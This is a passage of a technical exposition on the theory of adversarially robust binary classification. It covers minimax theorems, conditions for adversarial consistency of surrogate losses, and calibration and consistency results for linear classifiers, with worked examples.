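∫ S_ε(g) dQ ≥ ∫ g dQ′.

To prove it, take a plan γ that moves no mass farther than ε. For almost every pair (x, x′), the point x′ lies in the closed ball of radius ε around x, so S_ε(g)(x) ≥ g(x′). The left side depends only on x, which follows Q, and the right side only on x′, which follows Q′, so averaging both sides over γ gives the result.

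Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, also show that the left side is the supremum of the right side over the whole W∞ ball. There may be no Q′ that attains it. For example, suppose all the mass is at 0, ε = 1, and g(x) = x for x < 1 but g(1) = 0. The supremum is then 1, which the attacker can approach but never reach.

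Now we apply the inequality to φ(f) under P₁ and to φ(-f) under P₀. Let P′ = P₀′ + P₁′, and let η′(x) be the probability of label +1 at x after the attack. Then

R^ε_φ(f) ≥ ∫ φ(f) dP₁′ + ∫ φ(-f) dP₀′ = ∫ C_φ(η′, f) dP′ ≥ ∫ C*_φ(η′) dP′.

The middle equality is Step 1 of the classical argument, applied to the attacked distribution. No suprema over balls remain, so the integrand at each point depends on f only through its value at that point. The last expression does not involve f, so any attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial surrogate risk of every function. The same derivation with C and C* gives a lower bound on the adversarial 0-1 error.

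### The minimax theorems

The best of these lower bounds is exact. For the 0-1 error,

lowest value of R^ε(f) = highest value of ∫ C*(η′) dP′,

and for a surrogate loss,

lowest value of R^ε_φ(f) = highest value of ∫ C*_φ(η′) dP′.

The left side ranges over all Borel functions f, and the right side ranges over all attacks, which are pairs P₀′ and P₁′ in the W∞ balls around P₀ and P₁. Pydi and Jog were the first to prove such a theorem for the 0-1 error, and Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to surrogate losses in their 2022 paper. In both cases some attack attains the highest value, and we call it an optimal attack. We write P₀\*, P₁\* and P\* for its distributions and η\* for its label probability.

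The surrogate theorem assumes that φ is non-negative and non-increasing, tends to zero, and satisfies a condition weaker than continuity. It does not require φ to be convex, and this is essential because no convex loss is adversarially consistent.

The original version let f take the values +∞ and -∞. To remove them, the 2023 paper truncates f at -N and N and shows that the adversarial surrogate risk of the truncated function tends to that of f as N grows. Allowing infinite values therefore does not lower the optimum.

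Pydi and Jog describe the result as a zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker. On the left-hand side, the attacker moves second and can respond to f, while on the right-hand side, the attacker moves first and the classifier can respond to the attacked data. Moving second can never hurt the attacker, which is the inequality of the previous subsection. By the theorem, it also gives the attacker no advantage, provided that the attacker may split mass.

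In terms of the five steps, the theorem restores Step 2, but with the optimally attacked data in place of the original data.

Example A, with equal masses of opposite labels at 0 and 1 and ε = 0.6, is the simplest check. An attacker can move both masses to 0.5. All the mass is then at one point with η′ = 1/2, so the lower bounds are C*(1/2) = 1/2 for the 0-1 error and C*_φ(1/2) for a surrogate. These are the optima we found earlier from the value of f at 0.5. The attack is not unique, since moving both masses to any other single point between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same bounds.

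Example B has more than one optimal attack for the 0-1 error. One follows the earlier pairing of masses, moving 0.3 from each label to 0.5 and 0.1 from each label to 1.5, and leaving the remaining 0.2 of the mass at 2 in place. Another is the even split of the mass at 1. The table gives the lower bound from each.

| Attack in Example B | 0-1 | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
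| Pairing (η′ = 1/2 at 0.5 and 1.5, and 1 at 2) | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.555 |
| Even split (η′ = 0.6 at 0.5 and 1.5) | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.673 |
| Lowest adversarial risk | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.673 |

Both attacks are optimal for the 0-1 and hinge losses, but only the even split is optimal for the logistic loss. An attack that is optimal for the 0-1 error can therefore be far from optimal for a surrogate.

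An optimal attack depends on the data and the loss but not on any particular f, and it is a strongest attack against every function that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this might explain transfer attacks, in which a perturbation designed for one neural network also causes errors in another trained for the same task. This is still a conjecture for real networks, which are rarely close to the optimum over all measurable functions. They also suggest training the network and the attack together, instead of repeating the computationally intensive search for perturbations at every update of f.

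### What a minimising sequence must satisfy

The characterisation that Frank and Niles-Weed proved in 2023 is short:

*A loss φ is adversarially consistent if and only if C\*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).*

If the inequality fails, then C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), and Example E gives a minimising sequence with the wrong adversarial error. It remains to prove that the inequality is sufficient.

Fix an optimal attack for φ. By the minimax theorem, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is ∫ C*_φ(η\*) dP\*. The excess adversarial surrogate risk of any f with finite risk is therefore exactly the sum of three terms:

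- ∫ [C_φ(η\*, f) - C*_φ(η\*)] dP\*, the excess ordinary surrogate risk of f on the attacked data;
- ∫ S_ε(φ(f)) dP₁ - ∫ φ(f) dP₁\*, the extra loss on label +1 that an attacker could cause by responding to f instead of using the fixed attack;
- ∫ S_ε(φ(-f)) dP₀ - ∫ φ(-f) dP₀\*, the same quantity for label -1.

None of them can be negative, so along a minimising sequence f₁, f₂, ... each must tend to zero. This gives two conditions:

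(a) The sequence minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data.

(b) The fixed attack becomes, in the limit, a worst attack on φ(fₙ) and φ(-fₙ).

Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness. In optimisation, complementary slackness is a set of equations that link the solutions of a problem to those of its dual. This version is approximate because it holds only in the limit, which makes it useful for sequences that have no minimiser to converge to.

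Example A, with the logistic loss, shows why condition (b) is needed. If the attack moves both points to 0.5, the function f(x) = 0.5 - x is optimal on the attacked data, because f(0.5) = 0 is the best logistic prediction there. But a different attack does better against f. Moving the +1 point to 0.6 and the -1 point to 0.4 raises the logistic risk from 0.693 to 0.744 and makes f misclassify both points. The adversarial error of f is therefore 1, although its ordinary error with both points at 0.5 is only 1/2.

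The 0-1 error has a matching criterion. Suppose that, for some attack, a sequence minimises the ordinary 0-1 error on the attacked data, and that the attack causes as many errors in the limit as the worst attack does. Then the adversarial error of the sequence tends to ∫ C*(η\*) dP\*. This integral is a lower bound on the adversarial error, as it is for any attack, so the sequence minimises the adversarial error. To prove consistency, it is therefore enough to derive these two conditions from (a) and (b).

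Condition (a) carries over from the surrogate risk to the 0-1 error. The attacked data follow an ordinary distribution, and any loss with C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) is consistent in the ordinary sense, so a sequence that minimises the surrogate risk on the attacked data also minimises the 0-1 error on those data.

Condition (b) is harder to transfer because φ is continuous and the 0-1 loss jumps at zero. In Example E the classes already coincide, so leaving the data in place is an optimal attack for a convex loss. The best response to the failing sequence increases the φ-loss on label -1 by only φ(-1/n) - φ(1/n), which vanishes as n grows. Under the 0-1 loss, the same response turns every correct prediction on that label into an error.

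### Where the condition on φ enters

The transfer works if predictions on the attacked data stay away from zero. Frank and Niles-Weed obtain this by splitting the conditional risk into two parts:

C_φ(η, α) = ½[φ(α) + φ(-α)] + (η - ½)[φ(α) - φ(-α)].

Let a be the smallest non-negative number, possibly +∞, that minimises the bracket φ(α) + φ(-α). The condition C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) means that zero does not minimise it, so a is positive. Suppose η ≥ 1/2 and -a < α < a. The part with φ(α) + φ(-α) is strictly larger at α than at a. The other part is non-increasing in α, so it is at least as large at α as at a. Hence α has a higher conditional risk than a and cannot be optimal. The case η < 1/2 follows by exchanging the labels.

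No prediction between -a and a is therefore optimal at any label probability. The proof also needs predictions in a smaller interval, from -c to c, to be worse than optimal by at least a fixed amount. Let c be the largest number at which φ(c) is halfway between φ(0) and φ(a), so 0 < c < a. The excess C_φ(η, α) - C*_φ(η) is continuous and positive for all α from -c to c and η from 0 to 1. These pairs (η, α) form a closed and bounded set, so the excess has a minimum δ > 0 on it.

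For the ρ-margin loss, a = ρ, c = ρ/2 and δ = 1/4. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the optimal predictions are infinite, c is about 1.55 and δ is about 0.147. No convex loss has such a δ, because zero is an optimal prediction at η = 1/2.

The part of the attacked data where |fₙ| ≤ c adds at least δ times its mass to the excess in condition (a), so its mass is at most the excess divided by δ and tends to zero. With the ρ-margin loss, for instance, if a function's surrogate risk is within 0.01 of the optimum, its predictions lie between -ρ/2 and ρ/2 on at most 4% of the attacked data.

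We can now transfer condition (b). Take an input x with label +1 that fₙ gets wrong under some attack. The ball around x then contains a point where fₙ is zero or negative, so the worst surrogate loss at x is at least φ(0). Let x′ be the place where the optimal plan sends x. There are three cases:

- If fₙ(x′) > c, the loss at x′ is below φ(c). The pair (x, x′) then adds at least φ(0) - φ(c) per unit of mass to a quantity that tends to zero by condition (b), so the mass of such pairs also tends to zero.
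- If fₙ(x′) lies between -c and c, the bound from condition (a) applies, and the mass again tends to zero.
- If fₙ(x′) < -c, then fₙ is wrong at x′, and the fixed attack already causes an error.

So the fixed attack succeeds wherever any attack could, except on a share of the data that tends to zero. The argument for label -1 is the same with the signs reversed. Both conditions for the 0-1 error hold, so the sequence minimises the adversarial risk.

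For a convex loss, the argument fails in the middle case. Condition (a) allows predictions near zero wherever η\* = 1/2, and an attacker can change the sign of such a prediction while barely changing the surrogate loss.

The proof also shows that, for an adversarially consistent loss, every optimal attack on the surrogate is an optimal attack on the 0-1 error. This is because the adversarial error of the sequence tends to ∫ C*(η\*) dP\*, which must be the lowest adversarial error.

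The argument depends on the shape of the ball only through the existence and minimax theorems. Frank and Niles-Weed note that it extends to any set of allowed perturbations for which those theorems hold.

### The earlier partial result

Meunier and colleagues had come close to this result in 2022. They studied losses they call *0/1-like*, which are odd losses shifted by an amount τ, possibly zero, and rescaled to tend to 1 at -∞ and 0 at +∞. They proved that, for these losses, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest adversarial 0-1 error, and that the two problems have the same optimal attacks.

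Both results follow from the minimax theorems once one computes C*_φ. If η ≥ 1/2, then

C_φ(η, α) ≥ (1-η)[φ(α) + φ(-α)] ≥ 1-η,

because the two values of a 0/1-like loss never sum to less than 1. Letting α tend to +∞ brings the conditional risk down to 1-η. So C*_φ(η) = min(η, 1-η), the same function as for the 0-1 error, and the attacker maximises the same quantity in both problems.

From this, Meunier and colleagues derived that a minimising sequence for the adversarial surrogate risk also minimises the ordinary 0-1 error on any optimal attack. This transfers condition (a) but not condition (b). The result cannot be enough for consistency, because it also holds for the unshifted sigmoid, which fails on Example E. There the failing sequence has the lowest possible error of 1/2 on the optimal attack that leaves the data in place, but its adversarial error is 1.

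Their proof never used the shift. They thought the shift would drive predictions towards +∞ or -∞, which would supply the missing step, but they could not prove it. The conjecture that shifted odd losses are adversarially consistent remained open until the 2023 theorem confirmed it. The theorem applies directly because all of these losses satisfy C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

### A two-line proof for the ρ-margin loss

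For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed have a separate proof that needs neither sequences nor complementary slackness. It also gives a rate:

R^ε(f) - inf R^ε ≤ R^ε_φ(f) - inf R^ε_φ,

for every function f, every distribution and every attack radius. An excess adversarial surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess adversarial error of at most 0.01.

The ρ-margin loss is 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, and it is never below 0, so it is always at least the 0-1 loss and R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f). Its lowest conditional risk is min(η, 1-η), which equals C*(η). By the minimax theorems, the lowest adversarial risks for the two losses are therefore the highest values of the same quantity over the same attacks, so they are equal. Subtracting this shared value from both sides of the first inequality gives the bound.

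One can even avoid the minimax theorems. Given any f, let g equal ρ where f is positive and -ρ elsewhere. The ρ-margin loss of g is 0 where the prediction is right and 1 where it is wrong, so the adversarial surrogate risk of g equals the adversarial error of f. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is therefore no higher than the lowest adversarial error. Since the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, it is also no lower, so the two are equal.

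The hinge loss also lies above the 0-1 loss, but in Example A this gave only a trivial bound, because the lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest error. For the ρ-margin loss, both optima are 1/2. The constant function ρ/2 has a surrogate risk of 0.75 and an error of 0.5, so its excesses are 0.25 and 0, which satisfy the bound. A function that is -ρ at 0.5 and above, and ρ below 0.5, misclassifies both points under attack. Its surrogate risk and error are both 1, so the bound holds with equality.

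A very small ρ makes the loss harder to optimise, even though the bound does not depend on ρ. The loss has a non-zero slope only for margins between 0 and ρ, so as ρ shrinks, fewer inputs contribute to the gradient and the loss approaches the 0-1 loss it was meant to replace. Multiplying f by a constant has the same effect as changing ρ, so training can also move margins into the flat regions when ρ is fixed.

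Frank and Niles-Weed left bounds for other losses as an open problem, and Frank has since proved linear bounds for all adversarially consistent losses.

The same comparison also works in the other direction. The 2023 paper applies the minimax theorem for surrogates to the ρ-margin loss and obtains the minimax theorem for the 0-1 error without Pydi and Jog's set-function methods.

### Pointwise, but on an unknown distribution

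In ordinary classification, η(x) describes only the data at x, whereas the attacked label probability η\*(x) depends on the data everywhere. In Example B, the even split gives η\* = 0.6 at 0.5. Without the point at 2, the attacker sends all the mass at 1 to 0.5, and η\* there falls to 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. This is why removing that point changed the sign of the best logistic prediction at 0.5. Even a learner who knew η perfectly near 0.5 could not compute η\* there without solving the attacker's problem for the whole distribution.

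The reduction also depends on the loss, as the table for Example B shows. The classical argument uses the same distribution for every φ, but here the attack that is optimal for the logistic loss need not be optimal for another surrogate.

Condition (b) has no classical counterpart. At ε = 0 no attack can move the data, so S_ε(g) = g and the condition holds for every function. For positive ε it constrains f even where the attacked data have no mass. In Example A all the attacked mass is at 0.5, so condition (a) concerns only f(0.5). For a minimiser of the logistic risk, condition (b) also requires f to be at least f(0.5) on the whole ball around 0 and at most f(0.5) on the whole ball around 1.

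### From the true distribution to a sample

All of this assumes that the distribution is known. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how the lowest adversarial risk fluctuates when computed from n random samples. They prove central limit theorems showing that the fluctuation, multiplied by √n, tends to a normal distribution. One theorem measures the fluctuation around the average over samples, which may differ from the true value. Another measures it around the true value, but only after adding random noise to the inputs.

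Their attacker maximises the classifier's error minus a transport cost that depends on the distance moved. The hard ε-ball of this reference corresponds to a cost of 0 up to distance ε and infinity beyond it. The theorems do not cover this case, because they require a continuous, strictly convex cost that grows faster than the distance. The hard-ball cost jumps at ε and is constant inside the ball.

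Kim and Kwon propose the cost (distance/ε)^p with p > 1, which approaches the hard-ball cost as p grows, except at distance exactly ε. For moderate p the two can differ greatly. In Example A, moving both points to 0.5 gives the attacker an error of 1/2 at a cost of (0.5/0.6)^p. At p = 2 the cost is about 0.69, which exceeds the gain, so the lowest adversarial risk is 0. The lowest risk rises to about 0.34 at p = 10 and 0.47 at p = 20, compared with 0.5 for the hard ball.

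They justify the restriction with an example in which the hard-ball risk is discontinuous. Three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (-1, 0) in the plane, with ε = 1 and distances measured by adding the horizontal and vertical differences. The three balls meet at the origin, so the lowest error is 2/3. Shifting the third point left by any amount, however small, separates its ball from the other two, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. Example A behaves the same way at ε = 0.5.

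This rules out a general continuity argument, but not, by itself, a central limit theorem for hard balls. In samples from a few fixed points, only the points' shares vary. For Example A at ε = 0.6, let p be the share of the sample at 0. The lowest error on the sample is min(p, 1-p), which equals 1/2 - |p - 1/2|. It never exceeds the true value of 1/2, so its fluctuations around that value cannot be normal in the limit. If the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the lowest error in a large sample is almost always the share of the rarer class, and the limit is normal.

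The equal shares cause this failure, and Kim and Kwon's theorems must exclude a similar case. Their variance formula requires the dual problem to have a unique solution. For two classes with densities and connected supports, they prove uniqueness except when the optimal attack pairs all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other, as it does in Example A.

Kim and Kwon also bound the excess adversarial risk of a classifier that is optimal on the sample. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks on average like n^(-1/d), so at d = 10 halving it takes about 1,000 times as many samples. These results again need the smoother costs and cover only the 0-1 error. Kim and Kwon leave surrogate losses to future work.

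## Linear classifiers: calibrated losses that are not consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem applies when f can be any measurable function, but practical learners search a smaller class H. Here H consists of the linear functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1. The inputs lie in the unit ball, so every margin is between -1 and 1. The attacker moves x by a vector v of Euclidean length at most ε, where ε < 1.

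For this class the supremum disappears. Moving x by v changes f by w·v, which lies between -ε and ε by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and reaches those limits at v = -εw and v = εw. Over the ball around x, f therefore ranges from w·x - ε to w·x + ε. An input with label +1 is an error under attack when w·x ≤ ε, and an input with label -1 when -w·x < ε. If f(x) = 0 counts as an error under both labels, as it does in the papers discussed here, a single condition covers both cases:

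y w·x ≤ ε.

The adversarial 0-1 loss now depends only on the margin at x, so Step 1 holds again. The worst-case surrogate loss is φ(y w·x - ε), an ordinary margin loss shifted to the right by ε.

### A calibration test for linear classifiers

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) used this reduction to study which losses φ(y w·x) are H-calibrated, meaning calibrated when f must come from H. The results below follow the current version of the paper, a corrigendum that rewrites the original.

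Take an input x of length r > ε. (If r ≤ ε, every classifier in the class is wrong at x under attack, whatever the label.) As w varies, the prediction α = w·x takes every value from -r to r. When η = 1/2, a prediction between -ε and ε has adversarial error 1, and any other prediction has adversarial error 1/2. Under a calibrated loss, every prediction between -ε and ε must therefore have a strictly higher expected loss than the best prediction available at x.

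No convex loss does this, because ½φ(α) + ½φ(-α) is lowest at α = 0, which is in the middle of the strip. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* proves the same result for neural networks with one hidden layer and for all measurable functions.

For non-convex losses, Bao and colleagues assume that φ is bounded, continuous and non-increasing, and that φ(-α) > φ(α) for α between ε and 1. They also assume that the conditional risk is quasi-concave in α: it may rise and then fall, but never fall and then rise. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when

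φ(ε) + φ(-ε) > φ(α) + φ(-α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1.

The table applies the test to several losses, with τ for the shift to the right.

| Loss | φ(α) | Calibrated for unit-norm linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, logistic | convex | never |
| Shifted sigmoid | 1/(1+e^(α-τ)) | τ > 0 |
| Shifted ramp | min(1, max(0, (1-α+τ)/2)) | 1-ε < τ < 1+ε |
| Modified squared | min(1, max(0, 1-α+τ)²) | 0 ≤ τ ≤ ε, and some negative τ |
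| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1-α/ρ)) | ρ > ε |

Convex losses fail only because of inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Massart's noise condition excludes these inputs by requiring the label probability η to satisfy |2η-1| ≥ ξ at almost every input, for some ξ > 0. Bao and colleagues show that the hinge loss is then calibrated for every ξ > 0, and the logistic loss for ξ > tanh(ε/2). The logistic threshold follows from the loss's best prediction, ln(η/(1-η)), which lies outside the strip only if η is far enough from 1/2. At ε = 0.1, η must be below about 0.475 or above about 0.525.

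### What the corrigendum changed

The 2020 paper contains two separate mistakes. The first is in its definition of calibration. Calibration should compare a prediction at x with the best prediction at the same x, but the paper used the best prediction at any input, even though w·x can never exceed the length of x.

The shifted ramp loss shows the difference. With τ = 0.2, the sum φ(α) + φ(-α) is 1.2 for every α between -0.8 and 0.8. At an input of length 0.5, all available predictions are then equally good when η = 1/2, so predictions in the strip are no worse than those outside it. The loss passed the original test because that test compared the sum at ε only with its value at α = 1, which is 1.1. The correction narrows the admissible shifts from 0 < τ < 2 to the range in the table, which at ε = 0.1 is only 0.9 to 1.1.

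This also affects how to read the paper's MNIST experiment, which trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each other digit, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. The ramp loss did well, but it fails the corrected calibration test at that shift. Only the sigmoid loss passes, of the four compared, and it had a higher adversarial error than the hinge loss in seven of the nine tasks. The results therefore give little evidence that calibration predicts performance on these data.

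The second mistake was the claim that a calibrated loss is also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues refuted it in their paper on calibration, and Bao and colleagues withdrew it in the corrigendum. They now state that calibration implies consistency only under Steinwart's P-minimizability condition, which need not hold for linear functions.

### Example F: one direction for two points

H-consistency, or consistency for a class H, requires every minimising sequence of the surrogate risk within H to also minimise the classification risk within H. The reduction to margins does not guarantee this. Step 1 holds, but Step 2 can fail because the same w sets the prediction at every input.

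Example F has two equally likely inputs, (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, -0.98). Both have label +1 and, up to rounding, length 1. The attack radius is 0.1. The classifier w = (1, 0) has margin 0.2 at both inputs, so it withstands every attack. The classifier w = (0.2, 0.98) points in the direction of the first input and has margins 1 and -0.92, so it misclassifies the second.

| Classifier | Adversarial error | Hinge | ρ-margin, ρ = 0.5 | ρ-margin under attack, ρ = 0.5 | Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 |
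|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 0) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.690 |
| w = (0.2, 0.98) | 0.5 | 0.960 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.686 |

The ρ-margin and shifted sigmoid losses are both calibrated, and both give the second classifier a lower risk. For the ρ-margin loss, the lowest risk any direction achieves is 0.5, with or without the attack, and every direction that achieves it misclassifies one of the points. Two small margins are enough to withstand the attack, but their total loss is higher than that of one large margin and one error.

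At each point separately, some w has zero ρ-margin loss, so the pointwise minima average zero and the minimizability gap of this surrogate over H is 0.5. The gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss is zero, since w = (1, 0) classifies both points correctly. In Example A the gap came from overlapping balls, but here the surrogate's gap comes from the class H, so it remains even when ε = 0.

The hinge loss is not calibrated in general, but it selects the correct classifier here. For any convex, strictly decreasing loss, the average loss at two equally likely points is at least the loss at their average margin, and w = (1, 0) maximises that average margin. The hinge loss can fail when the masses differ. All margins are at most 1, so the loss is linear on this class and its minimiser points along the average of yx. With masses 0.52 and 0.48, that direction has a margin of only about 0.008 at the lighter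 point, and the adversarial error rises from 0 to 0.48. The labels are certain, so Massart's condition holds with ξ = 1. The hinge loss is calibrated under this condition but still selects the wrong classifier.

### No continuous loss is consistent for this class

Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous margin loss is consistent for unit-norm linear functions. They conclude the same about worst-case versions of continuous, non-increasing losses, since these are still margin losses after the shift by ε.

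Their distribution places the inputs uniformly on the unit circle. For an angle σ between 0 and π, the labels are:

- +1 at angles from 0 to σ, and from π+σ to 2π;
- -1 at angles from π to π+σ;
- -1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4 at angles from σ to π.

With attack radius ε = cos(σ/2), a classifier w can withstand an attack only on two arcs of width σ, one centred on w and the other on -w. If w points at angle σ/2, the first arc contains only +1 labels and the second only -1 labels, so w classifies every input on both arcs correctly under attack. No other direction does this. The lowest adversarial error is therefore 1 - σ/π.

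A consistent surrogate must also have its minimum at this direction, so the derivative of its risk must be zero there. Turning w slightly has the same effect as turning the labels the other way. The label probability changes only at the ends of the arcs, where w·x is ε or -ε, and the derivative is proportional to φ(-ε) - φ(ε). A consistent loss must therefore satisfy φ(ε) = φ(-ε).

The printed proof then varies σ and concludes that φ is even at all margins. This gives the contradiction, because an even loss has the same value for a correct prediction and a wrong one whose margins are equal in size. But ε varies along with σ, so this step only rules out a loss being consistent at every attack radius. At one fixed radius, the worst-case ρ-margin loss satisfies φ(ε) = φ(-ε) without being even, since it equals 1 for every margin up to ε.

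The points of Example F close this hole. Suppose some continuous φ were consistent at a fixed ε.

1. Move the two points along the circle until w = (1, 0) has margin ε + δ at both, for a small δ > 0, and give the first point mass p. The lowest adversarial error is 0, so a minimiser of the surrogate risk must be right at both points under attack.
2. For small δ, only directions close to (1, 0) are right at both points, and their margins are close to ε. As δ tends to 0, the lowest surrogate risk therefore tends to φ(ε), so no direction can have a risk below φ(ε) in the limit.
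3. As p tends to 1, only the first point matters. Its margin can be any number from -1 to 1, so φ(ε) must be the smallest value of φ on that range.
4. Now put all the mass on one input of length 1 with label +1. A classifier with margin exactly ε minimises the surrogate risk, but the attacker can lower its score to zero, so its adversarial error is 1. The lowest possible error is 0, which contradicts consistency.

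This argument works only in two or more dimensions, and it also covers worst-case losses. It holds even at ε = 0, so the impossibility is a property of fixed-length linear functions in general and does not require an attack.

### When realizability restores consistency

Awasthi and colleagues also give conditions under which an H-calibrated loss φ is consistent for a particular distribution:

- the lowest adversarial error within H is zero;
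- some function in H attains the lowest ordinary surrogate risk over all measurable functions.

The first condition makes the gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss zero. Under the second, a single function in H is optimal at almost every input, so the surrogate's gap is zero too. Step 2 then holds for both losses, and by Steinwart's theorem, calibration implies consistency. If the second condition holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens as the shortfall grows.

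In Example F, the first condition always holds. The second holds for the ρ-margin loss if ρ ≤ 0.2, because w = (1, 0) then has zero loss at both points. Calibration requires ρ > 0.1, so any ρ with 0.1 < ρ ≤ 0.2 works for this distribution. At ρ = 0.5, no unit-length w reaches zero loss at both points, and the surrogate selects the wrong classifier.

When the labels are certain, the second condition holds for the hinge loss only if all the data lie at two opposite points on the unit sphere. This is because zero hinge loss requires a margin of 1, which a unit-length w can reach only at inputs equal to yw.

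A companion theorem for worst-case surrogates places the second condition on the ordinary risk of φ, which is too weak. In Example F with masses 0.6 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the classifier (1, 0) has zero ordinary ρ-margin loss and zero adversarial error, so both conditions hold, and the worst-case ρ-margin loss is H-calibrated. But under attack the margins of (1, 0) fall to 0.1, which gives it a worst-case loss of 0.5. The classifier (0.2, 0.98) has a lower worst-case loss, 0.4, even though its adversarial error is 0.4. For the argument to work, the second condition must hold for the worst-case loss itself, so that one function in H is optimal throughout the balls around the data.

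Realizability is sufficient but not necessary. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (-0.3, -0.3), where the lowest possible adversarial error is positive. The excess adversarial error still tended to zero with the ramp and sigmoid losses. The hinge loss also came close to the optimum, but the logistic loss did not. When they increased the spread and flipped the labels of some positive examples near the boundary, the hinge loss no longer came close to the optimum.

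### Simulations on the circle and on two segments

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory with two distributions in the plane, approximating every risk with 10 million samples. The first is the distribution from their proof with σ = π/2, so ε is about 0.707. They compared the hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses, each shifted by 0.2.

The best direction is at 45 degrees, with an adversarial error of 0.5. Minimising each of the four losses gives a direction of about 7 to 8 degrees, with errors of about 0.526 where the paper reports them. These directions are so close because each loss is nearly linear for margins between -1 and 1. For the hinge loss, the average of yx gives the exact direction, whose tangent is 1/7.

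The paper labels the ramp and sigmoid losses as calibrated and presents both as counterexamples to the 2020 claim. Under the corrected test, a shift of 0.2 is too small for the ramp loss to be calibrated at this radius, so only the sigmoid is a valid counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim.

In the second distribution, each class fills a vertical line segment, and ε = 0.1. The +1 segment runs upwards from (0.109, 0) to the unit circle, and the -1 segment is its reflection through the origin. The classifier w = (1, 0) has margin 0.109 at every point, slightly more than ε, so its adversarial error is zero. The four shifted losses instead gave directions of about 76 to 78 degrees, close to the direction of the segments, with adversarial errors between 0.07 and 0.08. These directions give most points large margins but leave those near the lower end of the +1 segment and the upper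 end of the -1 segment vulnerable.

The convex loss max(0, ε/2 - α) meets both realizability conditions but fails because it is not calibrated. Its risk reaches zero on this distribution, but it is also zero for the classifier at 30 degrees, whose adversarial error is about 0.011. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 is calibrated and reaches zero risk only at w = (1, 0), so minimizing it gives the right classifier.

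The paper also plots adversarial error against sample size for the ramp loss and this ρ-margin loss. The error approaches its minimum on large samples with the ρ-margin loss but not with the ramp loss, where more data only bring the learner closer to the wrong minimiser.

### Why some losses are consistent over all measurable functions

These results concern a different class of functions from the theorem that the ρ-margin and shifted sigmoid losses are adversarially consistent, and they treat f(x) = 0 differently. These two differences explain the apparent contradiction.

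Meunier and colleagues' objection to counting zero as an error under both labels is fair for some of the results on convex losses. It does not affect the impossibility result for linear functions, because the four-step argument above uses only the label +1, where zero is an error under both conventions.

The positive result for the ρ-margin loss also holds under either convention. That loss equals 1 at zero under both labels, so it is still an upper bound on the stricter 0-1 loss. The comparison function g in the proof takes only the values ρ and -ρ, so it never equals zero.

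The class of functions explains the difference. In Example F, a measurable function can equal 0.5 on the balls around both points, so its worst-case ρ-margin loss is zero at ρ = 0.5. A linear function can also have zero loss if w is allowed to be longer. With w = (5, 0), the score is 1 at both points and at least 0.5 after an attack.

More generally, suppose that H contains only continuous functions and that kf belongs to H whenever f does and k > 0. As k grows, the worst-case ρ-margin loss of kf tends to 0 at inputs where f classifies every allowed perturbation correctly and stays at 1 elsewhere. If zero counts as an error under both labels, the lowest surrogate risk in H therefore equals the lowest adversarial error in H. The two-line proof applies unchanged, and the worst-case ρ-margin loss is H-consistent for every distribution. The result covers linear functions with weight vectors of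 any length, and one-hidden-layer networks with unbounded output weights, for which Awasthi and colleagues assumed realizability.

Allowing w to have any length causes two problems. The adversarial condition becomes y w·x ≤ ε‖w‖, so the margin at x no longer determines the loss. A learner may also approach the lowest surrogate risk only as w grows without limit, which pushes the margins into the flat regions of the loss.

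### H-consistency bounds

Consistency for a class describes only the limit of a sequence. An H-consistency bound gives an upper bound on the excess classification risk of each f in H in terms of its excess surrogate risk, and it includes the minimizability gaps to account for failures of Step 2. Both the lowest risk and the pointwise minima in these gaps are now taken over H.

Zhong's thesis, dated December 2025, gives such a bound for the worst-case ρ-margin loss. In the simplest case, H contains, for every input, a function that is at least ρ throughout the surrounding ball and another that is at most -ρ. The lowest conditional risk is then min(η, 1-η) for both losses. Since the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, the excess 0-1 error at each input is at most the excess surrogate loss there. Averaging over the inputs gives

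R^ε(f) - R^ε_H ≤ R^ε_φ(f) - R^ε_{φ,H} + G_φ - G,

where R^ε_H and R^ε_{φ,H} are the lowest adversarial risks in H, G_φ is the gap of the surrogate, and G is the gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss.

Linear functions w·x + b with |b| ≤ B may be too small to reach ρ at some inputs. The thesis accounts for this by multiplying the surrogate terms, including G_φ, by ρ/min(B, ρ). If B is half of ρ, for example, this factor doubles the surrogate terms.

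Both gaps are zero when some function in H has a margin of at least ρ throughout the ball around almost every input. That function has zero surrogate risk, so it is optimal at almost every input for both losses. The gaps can also cancel when they are nonzero. In the simple case above, they are equal whenever the lowest surrogate risk in H equals the lowest adversarial error. This is true when H is the set of all measurable functions, in which case the bound reduces to Frank and Niles-Weed's result, and when H is one of the classes closed under scaling.

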